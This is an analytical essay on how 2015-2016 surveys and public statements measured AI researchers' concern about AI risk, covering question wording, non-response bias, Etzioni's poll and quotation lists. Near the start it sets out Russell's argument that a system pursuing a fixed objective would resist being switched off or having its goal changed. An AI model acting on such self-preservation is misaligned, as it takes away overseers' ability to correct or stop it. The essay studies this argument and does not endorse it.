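A small example shows why this happens. Suppose a system has 100 hectares to divide between wheat and woodland, and its objective is to grow as much wheat as possible. It will plant all 100 hectares with wheat, because each hectare of woodland would reduce the harvest. Now suppose the owners actually want to maximise *w* + 10√(100 − *w*), where *w* is the number of hectares under wheat. Their best choice is 75 hectares of wheat and 25 of woodland, which scores 125. The system's choice scores only 100, because its objective didn't include woodland.

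A farm's owners would notice and change the objective. The second premise is meant to block this reply, because a system trying to finish its task has a reason to prevent anyone from switching it off or changing its goal. This premise is probably the easier of the two to dispute. A researcher might doubt that a machine would come to protect itself unless somebody built it to, or might expect designers to find and fix such errors while their systems were still weak. Others could accept every step but think that such systems were a century away.

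The extract that respondents read contains no date and does not mention extinction. Alexander thought that it put the usual case in a "very normal-sounding and non-threatening way", which probably helped it. The team then asked three questions about the problem:

| Question | Lowest | | Middle | | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does the argument point at an important problem? | Not a real problem: 11% | Not important: 19% | Moderately important: 31% | Very important: 34% | Among the most important in the field: 5% |
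| How valuable is it to work on today, compared with other problems in AI? | Much less: 22% | Less: 41% | As valuable: 28% | More: 7% | Much more: 1.4% |
| How hard is it, compared with other problems in AI? | Much easier: 7% | Easier: 19% | As hard: 42% | Harder: 23% | Much harder: 10% |

The paper's table lists the fourth answer to the first question as "an important problem". Respondents had chosen "a very important problem", so the paper slightly understates how seriously they took it.

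### Two opposite headlines

In the survey, 70% of machine learning researchers thought Russell had identified a problem of at least moderate importance, and 63% thought it less valuable to work on than other problems in AI. A journalist could truthfully report either figure without the other. If everyone who answered one question also answered the other, at least 33% gave both replies.

Grace (2017), in *Some survey results!*, wrote of broad support for both the premises and the conclusions of AI safety arguments. She noted that two thirds of researchers called the problem at least moderately important and a third thought it at least as valuable to work on as other problems. Her figures are right, and the answers do show support for the premises. But if the conclusion is that researchers should work on the problem now rather than on something else, the answers show little urgency, since only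 8% thought it more valuable to work on than other problems.

Researchers can consistently call a problem important and still rank it low for now. The most likely reason for the low ranking is that the problem seemed distant. Of the 118 people who responded to the item on misunderstandings, 74 described what they thought people got wrong about AI. AI Impacts sorted these comments into categories, and the most common, with 13 comments, was that people underestimate how far away general AI is at the current rate of progress. Another 10 comments said that people overestimate what AI could already do. Only two people said that the public overestimates the distance to strong AI. However, the question invited criticism of people who worry about AI, so some was to be expected. The problem's difficulty explains the low ranking less well, since only slightly more respondents thought Russell's problem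 harder than usual (33%) than thought it easier (26%).

Alexander multiplied the shares of respondents who thought that HLMI might come within ten years (50%), that an intelligence explosion was more likely than not (40%) and that Russell had a point (70%). He got 14%, and asked why only 5% ranked the problem among the most important in the field. His calculation assumes that the three opinions are unrelated, which he admitted he could not check. Also, the 50% were respondents who saw at least a 10% chance of HLMI within ten years, and many of them presumably thought it would take much longer.

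These answers bear on the weaker of Conn's two claims from December 2015, that most researchers now accepted the case for considering safety sooner rather than later. A majority did accept that there was something to consider, but the survey suggests that most did not see a need to consider it sooner, at least for Russell's problem.

### How much priority for safety research

The team asked how much society should prioritise safety research in general, compared with how much it already did. This question probably went to a different group of respondents.

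The definition was broad. Safety research meant any AI-related research "primarily aimed at minimizing potential risks of AI systems", beyond what improvements in capability would achieve anyway. The team gave four examples:

- making machine learning algorithms easier for humans to interpret, for the sake of safety
- research on long-term existential risks from AI
- formal verification, meaning mathematical proof that a system meets its specification
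- policy research on how to maximise the public benefits of AI

Only the second is specifically about long-term risk, so a researcher could reasonably have answered "more" because they wanted to know why an image classifier makes mistakes, even if they thought talk of extinction was absurd.

In the paper's table, 47% of respondents wanted more or much more priority for this research and 11% wanted less or much less. The text gives 48% and 12%. Rounding could explain the difference. For example, if 5.4% said "much less" and 6.4% said "less", the table would show 5% and 6%, but the total would round to 12%. When AI Impacts reported the 2016 results again in 2022, the totals were 49% and 13%, and the share who answered "about the same" had fallen from 41% to 38%. Rounding can't explain that drop, so the analysts must have cleaned the data differently or counted slightly different people. These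 differences are smaller than the margin of error of six to eight points, and in all three versions about half of respondents wanted more priority, roughly four times as many as wanted less.

In the heading for this result, Grace and colleagues wrote that society should prioritise research on minimising the risks, but their figure of 48% is just short of a majority. The answers also depend on what respondents believed about existing efforts, and few can have known how much money was going into AI safety in 2016. Someone who wanted a fixed amount of safety research would have answered "more" before the FLI grants and might have answered "about the same" after them.

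Even so, this is the best evidence on support from the period. Grace remarked that AI risk seemed to have become a mainstream concern, but that it was hard to tell from public statements alone whether the people voicing it were a loud minority or part of a much larger group. The survey makes it unlikely that only a minority supported safety research in this broad sense, but it does not show when that support arose.

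### How wording changed the answers

The team suspected that small changes in wording would affect the forecasts, so it asked about timing in two ways. One group gave the number of years until HLMI would be 10%, 50% and 90% likely. The other gave the probability that HLMI would exist in 10, 20 and 40 years. The 40 was a typing error for 50, but it made the two groups' answers easier to compare. The median answer in the first group was that HLMI would be 50% likely in 40 years. In the second group, the median probability for 40 years was 30%.

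Different people answered each version, so no individual was inconsistent. But the software assigned the versions at random, so the two groups should have held similar views, and the gap is probably a *framing effect*, a change in answers caused by a change in wording that should make no logical difference. Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues (2022), in *Forecasting AI Progress*, found the same pattern among a new group of authors in 2019. They estimated that asking for years rather than probabilities shortened forecasts by 57%, although the coefficient they report, −0.57 on a logarithmic scale, corresponds to about 43%. They cautioned that the result would not remain statistically significant after correcting for the number of factors they had tested, and called for research into why the effect occurs.

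A second change of wording had a much larger effect. The team asked some respondents about four particular occupations and then about the automation of all occupations, instead of about HLMI. Respondents put full automation much later than HLMI, with a median of 90 years for a 50% chance. It should come no later, because machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than people can do every occupation. When the team asked for probabilities instead, the median chance within 20 years was 10% for HLMI and 0.01% for full automation.

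That last comparison is the most worrying for the 5% figure, because it shows that when probabilities are low, two questions with nearly the same meaning can produce medians that differ by a factor of a thousand. Grace and colleagues asked about catastrophe in only one way, so nobody knows what a different wording would have produced in 2016. As in Müller and Bostrom's survey, the five boxes may have pushed the answer up, since an even split would give "extremely bad" 20%. But respondents first forecast a distant technology, which may have made the subject seem remote and pushed the answer down.

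AI Impacts had a similar problem in 2022, when it asked different respondents two new questions about human extinction or similarly severe disempowerment. The median answer was 5% when the question covered any future advance in AI, and 10% when it covered only cases in which humans failed to control AI systems. The second probability can't be higher than the first, because the first question includes all of those cases. AI Impacts suggested that the difference might be due to chance or to people's tendency to find a more specific story more believable.

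Grace was cautious about the 2016 figure from the start. She thought it notable that a group of scientists gave their own project a 5% chance of an outcome near human extinction, but added that it could "easily turn out to be misuse of small probabilities or something". In a 2018 interview for 80,000 Hours' *How well can we actually predict the future?*, she described researchers' direct answers about when HLMI will arrive as only a small amount of evidence. There is little reason to think their answers about its consequences are more reliable. Even an inaccurate forecast could show whether researchers were worried if it reflected what they thought, but the framing effects suggest that many of them had no settled number in mind.

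### The people who did not answer

In the paper's introduction, Grace and colleagues call their sample "large" and "representative". To check whether it was representative, they looked up public information about 406 respondents and a random sample of 399 authors who had not responded.

| | Respondents | Non-respondents |
|---|---|---|
| Mean citations | 2,741 | 4,528 |
| Mean years in the field | 8.6 | 11.1 |
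| Women | 5% | 10% |
| First degree in Asia | 31% | 34% |
| First degree in North America | 25% | 22% |

Respondents had about 40% fewer citations and two and a half fewer years in the field than non-respondents, and neither gap is likely to be due to chance. Grace and colleagues describe the differences in citations, seniority, gender and country of origin as small. That is fair for country of origin but not for citations or seniority.

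This matters only if junior and senior researchers hold different views. Grace and colleagues found that neither citations nor seniority predicted when a respondent expected HLMI. The region where respondents had studied did predict it. Those who had studied in Asia gave HLMI a 50% chance of arriving within 30 years, compared with 74 years for those who had studied in North America, but response rates barely differed by region. This is a good defence of the timing results, but it may not extend to the risk questions, for which Grace and colleagues report no such analysis.

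Even if seniority did affect views on risk, the bias would probably be modest. Suppose junior researchers make up 60% of respondents but 50% of the full list, and they put the chance of an extremely bad outcome at 10% on average, while senior researchers put it at 5%. The survey average would then be 8%, compared with 7.5% for the full list.

The sample also left out much of AI, since people who work on robotics or logic often publish elsewhere. Grace and colleagues cite a 2017 survey by the computer scientist Toby Walsh, in which the median date for a 50% chance of HLMI was 2061 among AI experts and 2065 among robotics experts, close to the 2057 in their own survey. They acknowledge that the groups could still differ on other subjects.

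A more serious possibility is that people worried about AI are more likely to answer, whatever their seniority. The fullest argument about this took place in January 2024, in the comments on Grace's post *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* (2024), which discussed a later survey with a response rate of 15%. A commenter called lilly argued that many AI researchers were not very concerned about risk, and that these people may never have opened the survey and would have answered differently. The commenter added that several leading medical journals want response rates above 60% before they will publish a survey.

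Grace replied that the invitation had not been that specific about the topic. She said her team had tried offering a higher payment of $100 the year before and, if anything, fewer people responded. She also asked where lilly had got the idea that most researchers were unconcerned, and why that source should be less biased than a survey. Lilly cited conversations with two computer science professors, one of whom thought the results did not match the views of friends and colleagues.

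Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, tried to estimate the size of the possible response bias. He thought it implausible that worried researchers were three times as likely as others to respond to a survey about "progress in AI". Response rates differed between groups, such as academics and people in industry, by at most a factor of about 1.5, and he expected opinions to have no larger effect.

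His reasoning applies to the 2016 survey. If a share *s* of respondents hold some view, and people with that view are *r* times as likely to respond as everyone else, the true share is *s* ÷ (*r* − (*r* − 1)*s*).

| View | Survey result | True share if *r* = 1.5 | True share if *r* = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russell's problem is at least moderately important | 70% | 61% | 44% |
| Society should give safety research more priority | 47% | 37% | 23% |
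| The chance of an extremely bad outcome is 5% or more | At least 50% | At least 40% | At least 25% |

If researchers who were concerned about risk were 1.5 times as likely to respond as others, which is Christiano's figure, the survey overstates concern but its general findings still hold. If they were three times as likely, most researchers would have dismissed Russell's problem, though a sizeable minority would still have taken it seriously. The survey could also understate concern, if sceptics were more likely to respond.

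Christiano's smaller figure seems more realistic for 2016, because people who knew only that the survey was about progress in their field had little reason to let their views about extinction affect whether they replied. They could still quit once they saw the questions, and about a quarter of those who started did so before answering the impact question. By then they had read about machines that outperform humans at everything, which may have put off some sceptics. Others will have run out of patience, and the data don't distinguish between these two groups.

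Christiano thought non-response was a smaller problem than most machine learning researchers' lack of thought about the long-term effects of AI. In 2016, a third of respondents said they had given little or very little thought to when HLMI would arrive. Another 28% said "a moderate amount", for which the questionnaire gave the example of reading something about it now and again.

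## The 2016 poll of AAAI fellows and the collections of quotations

In March 2016, two months before Grace and colleagues sent out their questionnaire, Oren Etzioni, chief executive of the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence, polled some of the most senior people in AI. Most of those who replied thought superintelligence was more than 25 years away, and he concluded that experts did not see it as a threat. That doesn't follow, because he had asked only about timing. Most of the other evidence cited in 2015 and 2016 consisted of public statements by named researchers, which both sides used to make claims about the whole field.

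### One question for 193 fellows

AAAI, the professional association that Horvitz had led, elects fellows for significant contributions to the field, usually over at least ten years. It sent Etzioni's anonymous poll to 193 of them, and 80 (41%) replied, according to AI Impacts' *Etzioni 2016 survey*. The only question was when "we" would achieve superintelligence, defined, following Bostrom, as an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field". No respondents chose the next 10 years, six (7.5%) chose 10 to 25 years, 54 (67.5%) chose more than 25 years, and 20 (25%) chose "never".

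Walsh (2017), in *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment*, lists Geoffrey Hinton, Rodney Brooks and Peter Norvig among the respondents to the 2016 poll. He writes that Etzioni suspected Müller and Bostrom's dates were too early because so many of their respondents worked on general AI. The suspicion was reasonable, since the AI experts in Walsh's own survey, 200 authors from two broad conferences, put a 50% chance of HLMI about two decades later than Müller and Bostrom's respondents had. Readers of a news website, most of them probably not experts, gave almost the same date as Müller and Bostrom's respondents.

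Etzioni published his results in *MIT Technology Review* that September, under the headline "No, the Experts Don't Think Superintelligent AI is a Threat to Humanity". He combined the last two groups, for a total of 92.5%, described anything more than 25 years away as "beyond the foreseeable horizon", and concluded from this that few experts saw a threat. He also printed some of the fellows' comments. One expected superintelligence to take centuries, and another called Bostrom "a professional scare monger" and compared him to Donald Trump, as BioEdge's *What the experts think of malign superintelligence* reports.

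He was more careful when Carmichael (2016) interviewed him for *The Beginner's Guide to the A.I. Apocalypse, 2016 Edition*. He accepted that malevolent AI was "a reasonable thing to think about" over 50 or 100 years, and objected mainly to treating it as urgent. The poll supports that position much better than it supports the headline.

### Dafoe and Russell's reply

Stuart Russell and Allan Dafoe, one of Grace's co-authors, answered Etzioni in the same magazine. In *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence* (2016), they pointed out that he had not asked his respondents about a threat from AI, whereas Müller and Bostrom had. They wrote that more than half of the TOP100 respondents saw at least a 15% chance that HLMI would be bad or extremely bad for humanity.

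Russell had also taken part in Etzioni's poll and answered "more than 25 years". By Etzioni's reasoning, that made him one of the experts who saw no threat, although he had been urging his colleagues to take the risk seriously. The same reasoning would have applied to Bostrom, who thought the estimates in his own survey put too little weight on a late arrival. Bostrom had written in *Superintelligence* that his argument did not depend on a breakthrough being close.

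Dafoe and Russell added that Etzioni could just as easily have written that 75% of experts considered superintelligence inevitable. That would have been an overstatement too, since people can expect something without thinking it inevitable.

Their figure for TOP100 is useful because the group's published mean of 21% for the two bad outcomes together could have come from a few very worried people. If more than half of the respondents gave at least 15%, the concern was more widespread than that. But "on balance bad" accounted for 13 of the 21 points, so a respondent could have reached 15% without giving existential catastrophe any probability. Only 29 of the 100 people on the list responded, so more than half could also mean only 15 people. That is weak support for the different title under which AI Impacts cites the reply, "Yes, the Experts Are Worried".

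In a response dated 2 November 2016, Etzioni apologised for printing the comparison with Trump. He agreed that the media had misrepresented Bostrom's work, and wrote that the two sides still differed on many details. He also said that claims about the risk of AI should rest on data, and that his article had provided it. He did not address the objection that none of his data concerned risk.

### What a date implies about danger

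Etzioni asked when superintelligence would exist, not how likely it was to be catastrophic if it did. Suppose one fellow is sure that superintelligence will arrive in 2060 and sees a 20% chance that it will be catastrophic, while another is sure it will arrive in 2035 and sees a 1% chance. By Etzioni's reasoning, only the first counts as unconcerned, despite seeing twenty times as much risk.

The 20 fellows who answered "never" presumably did not fear superintelligence, though they could still have worried about less capable machines. Any number of the other 60 might have feared it, so the poll is compatible with anywhere from 0% to 75% of respondents fearing superintelligence.

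Even as a forecast, the result is hard to interpret. Etzioni didn't specify how confident respondents should be, so a fellow who saw a 30% chance of superintelligence by 2041 would probably have chosen "more than 25 years", and so would one who expected it in 500 years. Walsh also thought the question was too ambiguous and the answers too coarse to support many conclusions.

The share who chose "never" may be the most informative result. Like the 2006 vote at the AI@50 conference, it suggests that sceptics were missing from the replies to Müller and Bostrom's survey, though both questions set a more demanding standard than HLMI.

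Dates affect how urgent a risk seems. Etzioni's conclusion would follow if a danger more than 25 years away did not yet deserve attention, and the answers about Russell's problem in the 2016 survey suggest that many machine learning researchers thought so. Whether they were right depends on how long the preparations would take. The World Economic Forum's *Two mistakes about the threat from artificial intelligence* (2014) gave a later date for HLMI than AI scientists usually did. It still called for more research straight away, on the grounds that making HLMI safe would probably take several decades.

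### The unworried researchers in the press

Journalists had been using quotations to make Etzioni's claim since early 2015. After Bill Gates expressed concern about superintelligence, Popular Science's *Bill Gates Fears A.I., But A.I. Researchers Know Better* (2015) asserted that genuine AI researchers were not worried about it, "now or in the future". In Splinter's *The case against killer robots*, Andrew Ng, then chief scientist at the Chinese search company Baidu, said he saw no "realistic path" from the work of the time to evil AI, and compared worrying about it to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. In the longer passage reproduced in the forum post *Andrew Ng dismisses UFAI concerns*, he allowed that Martian overpopulation might be a serious problem in hundreds of years, but said that working on it now was not productive.

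The "many scientists" in *Many scientists dismiss the fear of robots* (Sherman, 2015) were five people, including an economist and a professor of ethics. Another was Michael Littman, a computer scientist at Brown University, who had already called enslavement by machines "purely science fiction" in a January article for Live Science, according to *Michael Littman Refutes "Doomsday" AI Fears In Live Science* (Polhemus, 2015).

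In May the writer Ramez Naam answered the title question of Marginal Revolution's *What Do AI Researchers Think of the Risks of AI?* (2015) by quoting four researchers: Etzioni, Littman, Ng and Yann LeCun. Sherman had used the same Littman quotation two months earlier. A reader that spring could have read several articles about what AI researchers thought and found the same few people quoted in each.

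Some of these researchers were also rejecting ideas that Russell's argument does not require. Littman dismissed the prospect of computers "suddenly waking up and turning on us", and Ng doubted that AI was on a path to sentience. Russell's argument concerns a machine that is very good at pursuing the wrong objective, so a researcher could agree with everything Littman and Ng said in these passages and still accept it.

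Researchers whom journalists cited as sceptics in such articles did not necessarily oppose safety research. A blogger's *Review of "Artificial Intelligence: Rise of the Machines"* (2015) lists LeCun, Etzioni and Eric Horvitz, another of Sherman's five, among the signatories of the January open letter. FLI could therefore cite all three as supporters.

### Scott Alexander's list

Alexander thought that Naam and the others had cherry-picked their researchers, and in May 2015 he published his own list in *AI Researchers On AI Risk*, on Slate Star Codex. He said he had included only prestigious figures in AI who had made several strong statements about extreme risk from superintelligence, about a near-term "singularity", or both.

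Ten of the twelve researchers were alive, including Russell, DeepMind's co-founder Shane Legg, and Richard Sutton, co-author of the standard textbook on reinforcement learning. The other two were Alan Turing and his wartime colleague I. J. Good. Not all of the twelve were worried. Hans Moravec, a roboticist, expected machines to surpass people by 2050 and welcomed them as humanity's heirs.

Several of the researchers had held their views for years. Andrew Davison, a professor of robot vision, had taken the singularity very seriously since 2006, and David McAllester had led the discussion of long-term control on Horvitz's AAAI panel. So the list is some evidence against the idea that concern among established researchers began in 2015. It does not show how common that concern was, because Alexander left out everyone who disagreed or had no strong opinion. He also thanked people from FLI and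 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute for their help. Two days later, Krakovna (2015), in *What AI Researchers Say About Risks from AI* on FLI's website, recommended the post as a "comprehensive review" of what prominent AI researchers thought, although Alexander's omissions meant it could not be one.

The second half of the post, which argues that the two camps mostly agreed, is more persuasive. Alexander supported this with fuller statements from the researchers whom journalists liked to quote as sceptics. LeCun had said that even if an AI uprising was very unlikely and very far off, "we still need to think about it" and design precautions. Horvitz had told an interviewer that the stakes were high enough to justify some effort even if the chance was small. Alexander thought both camps wanted a few bright people to start on the problem and nobody to panic. They still disagreed about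 how soon to act and whether progress might become too fast for people to respond.

The 2016 survey later found similarly modest worry and fairly broad support for research. But LeCun and Horvitz were unusual among sceptics because they had thought about the subject enough for interviewers to ask them about it. Alexander admitted that he saw less evidence than he would like that most researchers with opinions understood that progress could be very rapid.

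### The symposium at NIPS

The symposium that prompted Conn's claim of a quick change, "Algorithms Among Us", took place in Montreal in December 2015. Its panels covered near-term issues, whether and when anyone would build human-level AI, and what research to do in case someone did. The programme in CSER's *NIPS 2015* lists 13 panellists, including a lawyer, an economist and Bostrom. FLI staff and volunteers helped organise the symposium.

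Krakovna (2015) reports in *Highlights and impressions from NIPS conference on machine learning* that Ng now compared worrying about AI risk to worrying about overpopulation on Alpha Centauri, having previously used Mars. He argued that even the best forecasters could not see more than five years ahead, which made longer predictions useless. Murray Shanahan, the moderator, replied that in that case nobody could rule out human-level AI in 20 years either. Shanahan was right, because Ng's argument counts against confident predictions of safety as much as against predictions of danger.

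LeCun compared the remaining obstacles to mountains in fog, some visible and an unknown number hidden. He saw no reason to build an instinct for self-preservation into a machine, though Russell had argued that capable systems would try to keep running anyway. Legg called AI safety "both overblown and underemphasized". He thought the media made the danger look too close, but that technical problems such as keeping a system's goals stable and making sure people could interrupt it deserved more work. Gary Marcus, a psychologist at New York University, agreed with Legg about preparing early and said that problems of security and risk had already appeared.

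The two reports from FLI differ on how far Ng agreed. Krakovna wrote that he endorsed long-term safety research, although it was not his cup of tea. Conn quoted him as saying he was glad that others were "studying ethical parts of AI". If Krakovna was paraphrasing this remark, she went further than his words, since the ethics of AI covers much more than long-term risk. Ng worried most about unemployment.

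Conn concluded that the panellists disagreed mainly about when to start work on safety, and hardly at all about whether to. That may well be a fair account of the discussion, but it is weak support for her statement about what most AI researchers thought, because the organisers had invited people with a range of views. The panel included Ng and LeCun from Naam's list and Legg and Shanahan from Alexander's. Almost 4,000 people attended NIPS that year, and neither report describes what the audience thought of the debate.

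### Two meetings in early 2016

LeCun and colleagues held a symposium on the future of AI at New York University in January 2016. Tegmark's notes for the Future of Life Institute describe optimism as a recurrent theme, about the pace of progress and what AI could do for the world. Tegmark had no obvious motive to exaggerate this optimism. But the answers to both surveys show that researchers can be optimistic in these ways and still be concerned.

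A month later Bostrom spoke at AAAI's annual conference in Phoenix. Vincent Conitzer, a computer scientist at Duke University who held one of the FLI grants, described the reaction in *Philosophy in the Face of Artificial Intelligence* (2016). He could not remember a more controversial speaker there in recent years. Some researchers complained on social media that the invitation gave Bostrom credibility he did not deserve. Others called for open-mindedness but, as far as Conitzer saw, did not endorse Bostrom's ideas. Etzioni got a supportive laugh by remarking that the talk contained no data, though he acknowledged that the subject made this unavoidable. Thomas Dietterich, then AAAI's president, doubted that an intelligence explosion would happen and asked what experiment could test the idea. Etzioni sent out his poll the month after the talk.

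Conitzer assumed that most of the field had paid the subject little attention and gone back to work. He thought this was because AI had lost funding and reputation more than once after extravagant early promises, and researchers had learned to avoid anything that looked like hype. His account fits badly with the idea that the subject had become respectable during 2015, at least among the people who complained, although the field's main professional association had given Bostrom a platform. Conitzer's guess about the researchers who said nothing is plausible, but he had no more information about them than anyone else.

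### Why a list of names has no denominator

When Grace published the 2016 answers to the impact question, she explained that a good collection of quotations can show that worry is no longer a fringe view. To learn how common it is, she wrote, a reader would also need to know how many researchers there are, how prominent they are, and what decides whose opinions get published.

If only 1% of the 1,634 authors on her survey's mailing list had been deeply worried about AI, that would still have been 16 people, more than Alexander's ten living researchers. If 99% had been worried, the remaining 16 would have been enough to fill Naam's list four times over. Both lists could therefore exist at almost any level of concern.

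Such lists also leave out moderate opinions. Someone who gives an extremely bad outcome a 5% chance, like the median respondent in 2016, is of little use to a journalist looking for a sceptic and would not have met Alexander's requirement of several strong statements. Researchers who surveyed the field years later similarly complained that "the loud voices of a few powerful people" were drowning out a wide range of views, according to Tech Brew (2025).

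In a passage that Alexander quoted, Russell said he was finding that senior researchers who had never expressed concern publicly were "privately thinking" that the field should take the issue very seriously. Some of them may have been polite to Russell because he was trying to persuade them. But if he was right, a count of public statements from before 2015 would understate how many researchers were already concerned.

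Quotations are good evidence against sweeping claims. One worried expert is enough to refute the claim that real AI researchers are not worried, and Alexander found several. Quotations can also show whether a person's views changed over time, which neither survey did. In early 2015, Ng thought long-term risk was too remote to work on, and he still thought so in December. LeCun signed the open letter in January and at the end of the year was unwilling to spend time on human-level AI. The public record of 2015 shows that these two supported other people's research but did not become visibly more worried.

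## Comparing the answers from before and after the conference

The impact question is the only question about risk that surveys put to AI researchers in nearly the same words before and after January 2015. In 2013 the TOP100 respondents gave an extremely bad outcome an average probability of 8%, and in 2016 the machine learning authors gave it an average of 9%. These averages show no clear rise in worry, but the 2013 figure is based on only 29 people, so a rise much smaller than a doubling would probably not have been detectable.

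### Why the headline figures seem to show a fall

Nearly all of the difference between the risk figures in the two papers' summaries comes from what they measure, so the lower later figure does not show that researchers had become far less worried. Müller and Bostrom report a chance of about one in three of a bad result, while *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* gives 5% for an extremely bad one. The first figure is a mean across all four groups, with both bad outcomes combined. For the TOP100 group and "extremely bad" alone, the mean is 8%. The second figure is a median, and the mean of the same answers is 9%.

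*Updated Look At Long-Term AI Risks*, a post on Scott Alexander's blog Astral Codex Ten, rightly separates Müller and Bostrom's technical groups from the others and gives about 7% for them. But it wrongly describes the 2016 survey as one of 1,634 experts, "5% of whom predicted an extremely catastrophic outcome". In fact, 1,634 people were invited to take the survey, and 5% was the probability the median respondent gave to such an outcome.

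The table sets out the published figures. The second column combines the two mainstream groups of 2013, weighting each by its number of replies.

| Long-run impact of HLMI | TOP100, 2013 (mean) | EETN and TOP100, 2013 (mean) | 2016 (median) | 2016 (mean) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extremely good | 20% | 25% | 20% | 27% |
| On balance good | 40% | 35% | 25% | 30% |
| More or less neutral | 19% | 19% | 20% | 20% |
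| On balance bad | 13% | 13% | 10% | 14% |
| Extremely bad | 8% | 7% | 5% | 9% |

The TOP100 figures are means, which add up to 100%, while the 2016 figures are medians, which add up to 80%. The apparent falls in "extremely bad", from 8% to 5%, and in "on balance good", from 40% to 25%, are therefore not evidence that anyone changed their mind. A few very worried respondents raise the mean for "extremely bad" but not the median, and the size of the gap varies from survey to survey. When Zhang and colleagues asked the impact question in 2019, the mean for "extremely bad" was 7% and the median 2%. AI Impacts repeated the 2016 survey in 2022 and 2023. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, reports that the mean fell from 14% to 9% between those two years while the median stayed at 5%.

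### The comparison with matching averages

Medians for TOP100 would be better evidence about the typical researcher, but calculating them requires the raw data, which the PT-AI website no longer provides. The closest available figure is from Dafoe and Russell, who report that more than half of the TOP100 respondents gave the two bad outcomes a combined probability of at least 15%. Nobody has published a matching figure for 2016.

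Means are available for both surveys. The mean for "extremely bad" rose by one point, from 8% to 9%, and the mean for the two bad outcomes together rose from 21% to 23%. Compared with EETN and TOP100 combined, the mean for "extremely bad" rose by two points.

Zhang and colleagues had access to the individual 2016 answers and summarised them differently. They scored the outcomes from +2 for extremely good to −2 for extremely bad, and multiplied each score by the probability the respondent gave that outcome. A respondent certain of a neutral outcome would score 0, and so would one who split their probability evenly between the best and worst outcomes. The 2016 average was 0.515, about halfway between "neutral" and "on balance good".

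The same score for 2013 doesn't require the raw data, because the average of a weighted sum is the weighted sum of the averages. For TOP100 it is:

(2 × 0.20) + (1 × 0.40) + (0 × 0.19) − (1 × 0.13) − (2 × 0.08) = 0.51

The two groups had practically the same overall outlook. The Greek researchers in EETN were slightly more optimistic, at 0.67, and the two groups together averaged 0.59. Applying the same formula to the 2016 means in the table gives 0.52, which is a useful check because AI Impacts and Zhang's team published their figures separately.

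The biggest difference is among the good outcomes. TOP100 respondents put 40% on "on balance good" and 20% on "extremely good", while the 2016 respondents put 30% and 27%. The total for good outcomes fell only slightly, from 60% to 57%. If anything changed, researchers came to expect a more dramatic future rather than a worse one. But the shift is smaller when EETN is included, and differences in the questions may explain it.

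### Differences that could hide or create a change

Two similar averages can conceal a real change if something else about the surveys happened to offset it. Four differences matter most.

The TOP100 authors were far more eminent than most of the conference authors on the 2016 list. If eminent researchers worry less than junior ones, the 2016 survey would show more concern even if nobody had changed their mind. Later evidence suggests this effect is small. Grace and colleagues report that senior and junior respondents in 2023 gave similar probabilities of an extremely bad outcome. That year they also added four venues, including the general AI conferences AAAI and IJCAI, and people who published there held similar opinions to those from the original two.

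This is reassuring but not conclusive. The 2023 survey took place ten years after Müller and Bostrom's, when ChatGPT had made the subject widely familiar, and few people in any survey are as senior as the TOP100. The TOP100 were also mostly American, whereas only a quarter of the 2016 respondents had taken their first degree in North America. Neither team published answers to the impact question by region, so it is unclear in which direction that difference would affect the result.

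Machines that met the stricter 2016 definition of HLMI would change the world more, so respondents should put more probability on the two extreme outcomes. The figures are consistent with this. TOP100 respondents put 28% on the two extremes combined, and the 2016 respondents put 36%.

The 2019 survey provides weak evidence about the net effect. Zhang and colleagues gave the strict 2016 definition to people who had also taken part in 2016, and a looser one to everybody else. The looser definition required machines to do more than 90% of economically relevant tasks better than the median person paid to do them. People who saw the strict definition were more pessimistic, scoring 0.15 lower (standard error 0.10). This difference could easily be due to chance, and the two groups differed in more than the definition they read. If the effect is real, the 2016 respondents would have given more optimistic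 answers to a question about Müller and Bostrom's HLMI. Matching the definitions would then show a slight fall in worry since 2013, not a rise.

The surveys also differed, more subtly, in how they described the worst outcome. Müller and Bostrom defined "extremely bad" as "existential catastrophe", while Grace and colleagues used "e.g. human extinction". In Bostrom's own usage, an existential catastrophe includes the permanent ruin of humanity's prospects as well as extinction, but the questionnaire didn't include this definition, and most of the TOP100 probably didn't know it. In the 2016 survey, extinction was only an example, so a respondent could also have counted a disaster that killed a billion people but from which humanity recovered. On balance, the 2016 wording was probably a little broader, which would have raised the answers.

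The effect can't have been large if respondents in 2016 read the label as those in 2023 did. In 2023, 38% of respondents gave "extremely bad" a probability of at least 10%. When Grace and colleagues asked explicitly about extinction or similarly severe and permanent disempowerment, between 41% and 51% gave a probability that high. If many people had been using "extremely bad" for lesser disasters, the share giving it at least 10% should have been higher than for the narrower questions, but it was lower.

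In 2016, Grace's team also added an example to the best outcome, "rapid growth in human flourishing", whereas Müller and Bostrom had given no example for it. This may be part of the reason "extremely good" scored seven points higher than it had in the TOP100 group.

The difference in invitations is the most likely of the four to have hidden a rise. Müller and Bostrom's invitation mentioned *Superintelligence*, which should have attracted people who already thought about the dangers of AI, while Grace's team did not reveal the topic. In 2023, respondents who had thought more about the risks gave higher probabilities to extremely bad outcomes, so the TOP100 average may have been too high. Müller and Bostrom's appeal to sceptics could have offset this, but such appeals seldom persuade people who think a questionnaire is a waste of time.

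A simple model gives an idea of how much this could matter. Suppose the TOP100 consisted of worried authors, who gave an extremely bad outcome a 20% probability on average, and others, who gave it 3%. An average of 8% means that about 29% of the replies came from worried authors. If they were twice as likely as the others to reply, they made up only 17% of the list, and the average for all 100 would have been about 6%. The rise to 2016 would then be three points instead of one, assuming the 2016 survey had no such bias.

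The definition and the label probably inflated the 2016 figure relative to 2013, and the invitation probably inflated the 2013 figure. There is no reason to expect these errors to cancel exactly. Nobody knows how large they are, and a correction of more than two or three points in either direction would be hard to justify.

### How large a change the surveys could have detected

Even without these differences, chance alone would make two surveys of the same population disagree. How much depends on the number of replies and on the *standard deviation*, which measures how widely individual answers spread around their mean. If the two surveys have standard deviations *s*₁ and *s*₂ and numbers of replies *n*₁ and *n*₂, the standard error of the difference between their means is:

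√(*s*₁²/*n*₁ + *s*₂²/*n*₂)

There were 29 replies from TOP100, and Grace counted 355 answers to the impact question in 2016. Neither team published a standard deviation for "extremely bad", so we have to assume one, and 15 percentage points is reasonable. Numbers that bunch near zero and have a long upper tail often follow a lognormal curve. If the 2016 answers did, with a median of 5% and a mean of 9%, their standard deviation would be about 13 points, close to the assumed 15.

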